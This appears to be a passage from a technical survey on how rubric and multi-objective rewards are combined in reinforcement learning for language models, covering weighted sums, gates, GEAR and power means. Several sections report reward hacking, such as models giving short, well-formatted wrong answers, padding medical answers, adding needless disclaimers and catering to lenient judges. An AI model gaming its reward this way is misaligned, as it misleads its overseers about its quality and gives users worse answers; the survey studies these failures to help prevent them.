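Appropriateness in the medical experiment falls under all three judges, but the size of the fall varies. It is 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 with GPT-5.6-luna, and 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. On a set of criteria with physicians' verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement, close to the average physician's 0.65. It did worst on complex responses, where it scored 0.45 and the average physician scored 0.57. No physicians rated the trained models' answers.

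None of the trained rewards restored the original model's appropriateness. The two judges' results also conflict on whether ProRubric improved the medical model overall. In blind comparisons with the original, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model in 132 pairs and the original in 64, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the ProRubric model in 40 and the original in 162.

The results don't show that strict conjunction is the right form for the reward. A version of ProRubric that scored each group from 0 to 3 reached an appropriateness of 36.3, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. A single holistic score did equally well. In all of these versions, the judge no longer scores each criterion separately.

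The new aggregation also changed the judge's task. The judge read several criteria at once and gave one verdict on the group, rather than a verdict on each criterion as it did for the weighted sum. This may have made it less likely to credit a passing mention, so some of the improvement could come from the change in judging. A cleaner experiment would keep the separate verdicts and multiply them within each group.

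### When the sum has the right optimum

In the shoe budget example, the highest-scoring answer was the wrong one, so a more thorough search could only make the result worse. A sum can also fail when its highest-scoring answer is what the developer wants, if training settles on a different answer. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) report this kind of failure in mathematics in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*.

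The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 problems, using GRPO and three equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. The format reward is 1 if the response consists of a marked reasoning section followed by a marked answer. The length reward is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (the units of text a model processes) and falls to 0 at 3,000. A correct, well-formatted response of up to 2,800 tokens gets the maximum total of 3, so the highest-scoring response is also the desired one.

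Between steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had begun to give mostly short, correctly formatted, wrong answers, each of which received a reward of 2.

GRPO makes it hard to recover from this. If all eight answers to a problem are short and wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. A correct answer without the required format also gets a reward of 2, so GRPO doesn't favour it over a wrong answer with the right format.

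The final results on three sets of competition problems show what the model lost. Each total is the sum of the average scores on the three sets, with a maximum of 3.

| Model | MATH-500: accuracy, total | AMC: accuracy, total | AIME: accuracy, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.4%, 2.21 | 55.3%, 1.32 | 26.0%, 0.61 |
| Fixed equal weights | 72.0%, 2.65 | 33.8%, 2.19 | 6.8%, 1.94 |
| Weights that favour recent improvement | 81.6%, 2.77 | 53.9%, 2.49 | 17.9%, 2.01 |
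| Adaptive weights | 86.6%, 2.72 | 63.6%, 2.12 | 32.0%, 1.16 |

The third row shows a model trained with an earlier method that gives more weight to whichever reward has improved most recently. This model has a higher equal-weight total on all three sets than the model trained on that total. Training with fixed weights therefore did not find the model with the highest total, which is strong evidence of a trap.

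On the hardest problems, however, the sum itself may favour a short guess. Suppose a full attempt ends in a correct, complete answer with probability q, and otherwise runs past the length limit and gets nothing. Its expected reward is 3q, while a short wrong answer always gets 2, so the full attempt is better only if q is above 2/3. The original model was right 26% of the time on AIME, well below that threshold. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since the model with the highest accuracy on AIME has a much lower total than the one trained with fixed weights. Format and length can compensate for a wrong answer, and changing the training algorithm alone would not remove that incentive.

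Yuan and colleagues' own remedy, in the last row, gives a reward more weight when its score is below the average of the three, varies widely or has stopped improving. At any one step the model still trains on a weighted sum, so the remedy adds no interaction term. It raised average accuracy over the three problem sets from 37.5% to 60.7%, compared with 55.9% for the original model. Using fixed weights, with accuracy weighted twice as much as each of the other rewards, raised it only to 45.9%.

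Changing the training algorithm also helped. With the same equal-weight sum, average accuracy was 54.3% under PPO, an older algorithm that learns to predict the reward an answer will get, and 52.5% under GDPO, which rescales each reward separately within the group before combining them. The large loss of accuracy therefore came from using the sum together with GRPO.

A second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, did not collapse. Its average accuracy rose from 8.5% to 15.9% with fixed equal weights and to 18.6% with adaptive ones. The main figures come from single training runs, so small differences may be due to chance. In tests of other settings for the adaptive method, Qwen's average accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 60.7%, and two settings left it slightly below the original model's.

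The same problem can appear when a model must both answer a question and cite sources. In one example, the correct answer was Rob Davies, and his name was in the documents supplied to the model. The model cited the right document and described the Department of Trade and Industry, but never named him. On ELI5, a set of questions requiring long answers, training with equal weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's correctness from 21.7 to 14.8 while raising citation quality from 38.9 to 71.7. Adaptive weights raised correctness to 65.3 and citation quality to 77.0, so the two goals did not conflict. In a third setting, where the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the scores tended to rise together, and fixed weights did almost as well as adaptive ones.

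The medical rubrics may involve both kinds of failure. Unless the criteria conflict, an answer that meets all of them gets the maximum reward under both the weighted sum and the groups. Grouping the criteria without rewording them therefore mainly changes which incomplete answers score well, and so what the model learns first. But the physician criteria also include clear and direct advice. If the training rubric omits this, an answer can get a perfect score even if the emergency referral is hard to find.

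### Missing criteria and lenient judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already observed higher rubric scores alongside worse answers. They blame incomplete rubrics, which are a case of missing features, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points to a missing interaction between features.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using a fairly reliable judge. Three stronger models then compared its answers with the original model's. When given the rubric, the stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

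Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or other faults. Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the model satisfied more of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6% to 42.5%, and slightly fewer of the second. Its answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

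This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues say, and comes from one run per configuration. They did not train a model on a more balanced rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test closer to this, in which the researchers added one criterion to every rubric. To meet it, an answer must address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The table gives appropriateness on the physician criteria.

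| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion to the weighted sum gains 8.2 points, about as much as the 8.9 gained by grouping the original criteria without rewording them. The experiments therefore support both explanations. ProRubric and the added criterion together gain 17.1 points, so neither replaces the other. Even the best combination scores 10 points below the original model.

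The added criterion may overstate the case for missing criteria, because its requirements are nearly the same as those of the physician criteria. It also has a large weight, equal to that of an average ProRubric group, and depends mostly on length. The training judge failed 54.0% of the original model's answers on it. That share rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

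A lenient judge is another possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria that a model was newly credited with meeting during training. In medicine, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the better judge. In about a third of the rejected cases across all their runs, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted a response that met only one. This is a particular concern for conjunctive groups, which require many things at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem by giving judges known biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as catering to the training judge.

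Something similar may have happened in the aggregation study. On 27.5% of the physician criteria, Doubao-lite passed the original model's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training on the weighted sum, that share rose to between 44% and 46%. The trained model's answers therefore looked better to Doubao-lite, which is related to the judge used in training. Leniency can't fully explain this, though, because appropriateness also fell under Doubao-lite's grading.

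Both aggregation studies used small research models, so we can't tell from them how common these failures are in deployed systems. Some developers do correct for one symptom, which is that long answers get higher rubric scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives HealthBench scores with and without an adjustment for length. On one version of the benchmark, the adjustment subtracts about 2.9 points for each 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Training on the weighted sum added 8,700 characters to the average medical answer, which at that rate would lose about 26 points, far more than the 5.5 points gained in coverage. An adjusted score would have exposed the problem in this case, but it would be less reliable for shorter answers that still miss the main decision, like those of the model trained with half the length limit.

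## Non-additive reward designs and what they cost

ProRubric's grouped criteria are one of several alternatives to the plain sum. Only some of these alternatives contain interaction terms, which make the credit for one criterion depend on another. The rest transform each score separately and then add the results.

### Steeper penalties for low scores

Developers often train a chatbot on the sum of a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, so a dangerous answer can make up for its harm by being very helpful. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, transform a score r before adding it. The version they chose is

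T(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above the threshold τ, and

T(r) = β(r − τ) otherwise.

They set τ = 0 and β = 2 and transformed only the harmlessness score. Each extra point of harmlessness then adds 2 to the reward while the score is below the threshold, and less and less as the score rises above it.

Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, while answer B scores 1.5 and 1. Under the plain sum, A ranks higher, with 3 to B's 2.5. Under the transformed reward, A gets 5 − 4 = 1 and B gets 1.5 + ln 2, or about 2.2, so B ranks higher. But if A's helpfulness rises to 7, its transformed reward is 3 and it ranks above B again. Because the new reward is still additive, helpfulness can still make up for harm, though it takes more helpfulness to do so.

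Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, separately on the plain sum and the transformed reward, then had a larger model compare the answers. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, and the model trained on the transformed reward won 75% of the rest. On helpfulness, it won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The model trained on the plain sum had learned to inflate its harmlessness score with disclaimers, such as saying it was not a doctor when asked about hot dog toppings.

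The result depends heavily on the settings. With the logarithm above the threshold but no extra penalty below it (β = 1), the model won only 7% of untied helpfulness comparisons, because it often avoided the question. With the extra penalty but no logarithm, it won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness. Most of the benefit may therefore come from giving harmlessness more weight when it is low. The main comparison used an equally weighted sum, so it doesn't show whether a sum that gave harmlessness more weight would have done as well.

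### Equal weights with unequal effects

Transforming scores can also correct for differences in how a judge uses its scale from one criterion to another. Some judges give each criterion a continuous score, such as the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* defines a criterion's gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of answers that don't. If three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10, meeting the first adds more to the total than meeting both of the others. With Mistral-7B as the judge, gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

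Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain, which is the obvious remedy, can make the reward rank answers less accurately. When the researchers did this using the correct verdicts, the share of answer groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Rescaling also magnifies noise in criteria with small gains relative to noise in the others. Dividing by a gain of 25 reduces random variation of 4 points to 0.16, but dividing by a gain of 5 reduces it only to 0.8.

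They then compared several transformations. The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly on one dataset.

| Score before adding | Mistral-7B as judge | Qwen3.6-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.3 | 84.9 |
| Converted to a probability | 74.6 | 85.1 |
| Converted to yes or no | 31.4 | 62.8 |
| Clipped to the group's typical range | 77.2 | 85.4 |

Clipping, the paper's own method, stops one extreme score from deciding the ranking. It also worked best in training, where it raised a writing score from 43.3 to 52.2, while training on unchanged scores raised it to 45.8. But a better judge improved ranking much more than clipping. Yes-or-no verdicts did badly partly because they produce many ties, which count as errors.

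All these rewards are sums, and the paper defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria an answer meets. The study therefore can't show whether interactions matter, but it shows how much information a reward can lose by reducing each score to pass or fail. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, and reports gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points over standard GRPO on hard criteria.

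### Essential criteria as a gate

A gate switches the rest of the reward on or off, as a threshold does. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics divide criteria into essential and additional ones, and the reward is

R = gate × (w1s1 + w2s2 + ... + wmsm),

where each s is a score from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. A separate format rule also removes the reward for faults such as endless repetition.

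Suppose the question is what time a clock shows. Giving the right time is essential and has a weight of 3, while describing the hands and naming the type of clock are additional and have a weight of 1 each. An answer with the wrong time and both descriptions gets 2 out of 5 points under the sum, but 0 under the gate.

Yu and colleagues compared their full method with a reward for verifiably correct final answers. The original model averaged 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. Training on three different datasets raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward, and to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the full method. The full method also added the rubric and rescaled the scores, so these gains can't be attributed to the gate alone. Measuring the gate's contribution would require training on the same rubric without it.

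The gate makes the reward more sensitive to judging errors. In a test on 1,000 ordinary responses, the judge got 95.0% of individual verdicts right, but got every verdict right for only 87.3% of responses, even though each rubric had only about three criteria. Suppose a perfect answer is judged on ten equally weighted essential criteria, and the judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting each one. The answer loses 5% of its reward on average under a weighted sum, but with a gate it gets no reward 40% of the time.

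Wrongly accepting a criterion is also harmful, because training can reinforce whatever misled the judge. Where possible, Yu and colleagues have the judge only extract a value from the answer, and a program then checks that value. On answers written to deceive the judge, the false-positive rate was 18.0% with the program and 21.2% without it.

Rescaling can make the gate stricter than its designer intended. Before applying the gate, Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group of answers to the same question. If every answer scores above the pass mark, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the scores on two essential criteria range from 0.92 to 0.99. An answer that scores 0.98 on each will have rescaled scores slightly below 1. Under the formula, both criteria then count as only partly met, so the answer gets no reward.

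### Partial credit for dependent criteria

A softer design reduces the credit for a criterion when an answer fails its prerequisite. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of an answer that uses evidence but gets the facts wrong. A weighted sum still rewards the use of evidence. Their method, GEAR, represents such dependencies as a graph for each question. If criterion i has a single prerequisite j, its adjusted score is

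q_i = p_i × [λ + (1 − λ)q_j],

where p_i is the judge's score for i and q_j is the adjusted score of the prerequisite. With several prerequisites, GEAR multiplies by one such bracket for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores, divided by the total positive weight.

The constant λ is the share of credit that remains when the prerequisite fails completely. Lv and colleagues use 0.6 for weak prerequisites and 0.2 for strong ones. They use 0 when a criterion applies only in certain situations. For example, a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should count only if the answer gives medical advice. At λ = 1 the formula reduces to the plain sum. For any smaller λ, it includes an interaction term, the product of p_i and q_j.

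Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.1 on accuracy and 0.9 on use of evidence. With equal weights, the plain weighted sum is 0.5. If accuracy is a strong prerequisite, the evidence score falls to 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.25, and the reward falls to about 0.18.

GEAR is also less sensitive than a hard gate to small judging errors. If the accuracy score moves from 0.49 to 0.51, a gate with a cut-off of 0.5 raises the evidence score from 0 to 0.9, while GEAR raises it only from 0.53 to 0.55.

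Lv and colleagues trained two models with three aggregations and kept everything else the same. The table shows average scores on three benchmarks, over three runs.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum on every benchmark with both models. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, requiring groups of criteria to be met together did better than the sum. This may be because the judge in that study read each group as a whole, whereas with a gate on separate verdicts, one mistaken verdict can remove the credit for other criteria. The studies also used different models and outcome measures, so the reason for the different results is still unclear.

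GEAR's main drawback is that a person or another model has to specify which criteria depend on which for every question. If the graph omits a real dependency, the reward simply adds the scores for those criteria. If the graph includes a false dependency, good answers lose credit they deserve.

### Between the sum and the minimum

The designs above fix the aggregation before training. A learner could instead estimate it from people's judgments. Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues, in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study a policy maker who combines the utilities of d people into one overall value. They assume this value is a power mean,

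M = (w1u1^p + w2u2^p + ... + wdud^p)^(1/p),

where the weights add up to 1. At p = 1 this is a weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes a weighted geometric mean, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the minimum. In one of their examples, a policy gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 each. The average prefers the first policy and the minimum prefers the second. With equal weights, the preference switches at p ≈ 0.63.

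The same formula can combine features instead of people. In the shoe example again, the budget is $60, left shoes cost $2, right shoes cost $4, and each pair is worth 10. If we allow fractions of a shoe, an assistant that maximizes a power mean with equal weights buys the following.

| p | Left shoes | Right shoes | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 5 | 50 |
| 0 | 15 | 7.5 | 75 |
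| −1 | 12.4 | 8.8 | 88 |
| −10 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Minus infinity | 10 | 10 | 100 |

For every finite p, some additive model with curves ranks these baskets in the same order, because the outer power 1/p only rescales the total. So a sum can come close to the right choice here if its curves are steep enough. But we can't infer the right p from the household's purchases, because the power mean of two equal numbers is the same for every p.

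With more informative data, learning p takes few comparisons. Pardeshi and colleagues show that the number needed grows at most in proportion to log d if the weights are known and d log d if they are not, while the number of pairwise interaction terms grows as d². If a fraction ρ of the comparisons have the wrong answer, the required number is multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is about 1.6 when 10% are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

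The researchers tested their algorithm on utility functions that an earlier project had estimated for 18 people involved in a food donation service. They chose the values of p and simulated the overall judgments. When the algorithm learned from numerical ratings with a true p of 2.72, its estimates of p became more accurate with more data. Its estimates varied more when it learned from comparisons with a true p of −1.62. The researchers suspect that changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative. Negative values are also the ones that matter most for paired goods. Because the judgments were simulated, the experiment doesn't show that real policy makers use a power mean.

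### Asking for the value of bundles

A learner can find paired goods more directly by asking what particular bundles are worth. Zinkevich, Blum and Sandholm, in *On Polynomial-Time Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, build preferences from three kinds of gates. SUM adds its inputs, MAX takes the largest, and ALL adds its inputs but gives zero if any of them is zero. For example, a holiday might need both a flight and a hotel, with several of each available, so MAX would select the best flight and the best hotel and ALL would combine them. Another gate, ATLEAST, gives zero unless enough inputs are positive, as for a traveller who wants to go only if she can go out on at least three nights.

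A program can learn a preference formula built from SUM, MAX and ALL by asking a number of questions proportional to n², where n is the number of items, if each item appears only once in the formula. Without such a restriction, the number of questions can grow exponentially with n.

They also study people who have a list of tasks, each of which needs a particular set of items. The procedure for finding these sets is simple:

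1. Ask for the value of all the items together.
2. Remove one item at a time, and put it back if the value drops to zero without it. What remains is a set that has value only when complete.
3. Repeat to find the next set. From now on, whenever a bundle contains a set already found, subtract that set's value from the answer. Stop when nothing is left to explain.

For the camping kits, all four items together are worth 2. Without the stove, the kit is still worth 1, so the stove stays out, and removing the gas canister as well doesn't change the value. Removing either the torch or the battery then brings the value to zero, so these two form a set worth 1. Another round identifies the stove and gas canister as the other set. For 20 items that form ten pairs, the procedure needs about 200 answers, compared with more than a million possible bundles.

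Once the program has the formula, it can also optimize it efficiently if each item appears once and has its own price. An assistant that shops for one household therefore doesn't need an additive model to keep the computation manageable. Dividing items between two people who both have such preferences is much harder in general.

The procedure requires people to answer with exact numbers, because it depends on incomplete sets being worth exactly zero. If the hiker values a lone stove at 0.01, the program may treat the stove as a complete set of its own. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that small errors do limited harm when the formula contains only SUM and MAX, but that result doesn't cover ALL, the gate that represents paired goods.

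### When people do not hold the rule

A reward with a gate can do harm if people would accept the trade-off it forbids. Suppose the workshop has no safety threshold, and a plan is worth 3 for each unit of effort in production and 1 for each unit in safety. The best plan puts all ten units into production and is worth 30. A designer who wrongly requires at least 3 units of safety gets a plan worth 24, and one who requires 8 gets a plan worth 14. In the original workshop, where the threshold was real, leaving it out of the reward lost the entire value of 21. A mild gate added by mistake may lose much less value than omitting a real threshold, but a strict one can lose more than half the value.

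A gate also gives the same score to every outcome that fails it. If a shortage limits safety to 2 units and the gate requires 3, every plan scores zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer a good plan to a bad one. Language model training with GRPO has the same problem when all the answers to a question fail an essential criterion. This is less likely with about three criteria, as in Yu and colleagues' rubrics, than with 30. Partial credit, as in GEAR, restores some of the differences in score but again allows some compensation.

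### Keeping the sum and limiting its use

A designer who doesn't know which features interact can keep the additive model and restrict how the agent uses it, most simply by limiting optimization pressure. The best-of-n bound holds whatever form the error takes, so the designer doesn't have to guess the interactions. In the medical experiment, training the model to copy the best of six sampled answers preserved appropriateness better than any of the trained rewards did.

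But a limit can be too weak. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained both of their models with a KL penalty, and the one trained on the plain sum still learned to add irrelevant disclaimers. Another option is to stop training early. Yu and colleagues found that performance with the final-answer reward often rose at first and then levelled off or fell, so they kept the best saved version of each model. This works only if the developer can measure performance separately from the reward.

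Limiting the search also gives up real improvements. If the price of left shoes falls to $1, an assistant that only repeats past purchases won't buy the two extra pairs the household could now afford.

An assistant can keep some of these gains by asking before it makes an unfamiliar trade-off. At the original prices, it would propose thirty left shoes, and the household would reply that they are worthless. If the assistant then returns to the usual plan, that one question prevents the whole loss. If it only rules out that basket and keeps optimizing the same additive model, it next proposes 28 left shoes and one right shoe. Even if it considers only baskets that use the whole budget, the household must refuse ten of them before it proposes ten pairs. The assistant could instead discover the interaction in three questions, by asking for the value of a left shoe, a right shoe and a pair.

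This is easier for the person than specifying a gate. The workshop's managers can reject a plan that includes no safety effort even if they don't know exactly where the threshold is. But the assistant still has to recognize that a trade-off is unfamiliar. A kit with only a stove and a torch occurs about once in 550 kits, so it is rare in a large dataset but not new. If the assistant asked about every rare combination, it could ask more questions than anyone would answer.

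Asking people works best when an agent makes a few large decisions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained their model for 20,000 steps with 32 examples in each, or 640,000 examples, far more than people could review one by one. At that scale, developers can ask people about a sample of answers, preferably those where the reward has risen most, and use the results to decide when to stop training or which interaction to add.
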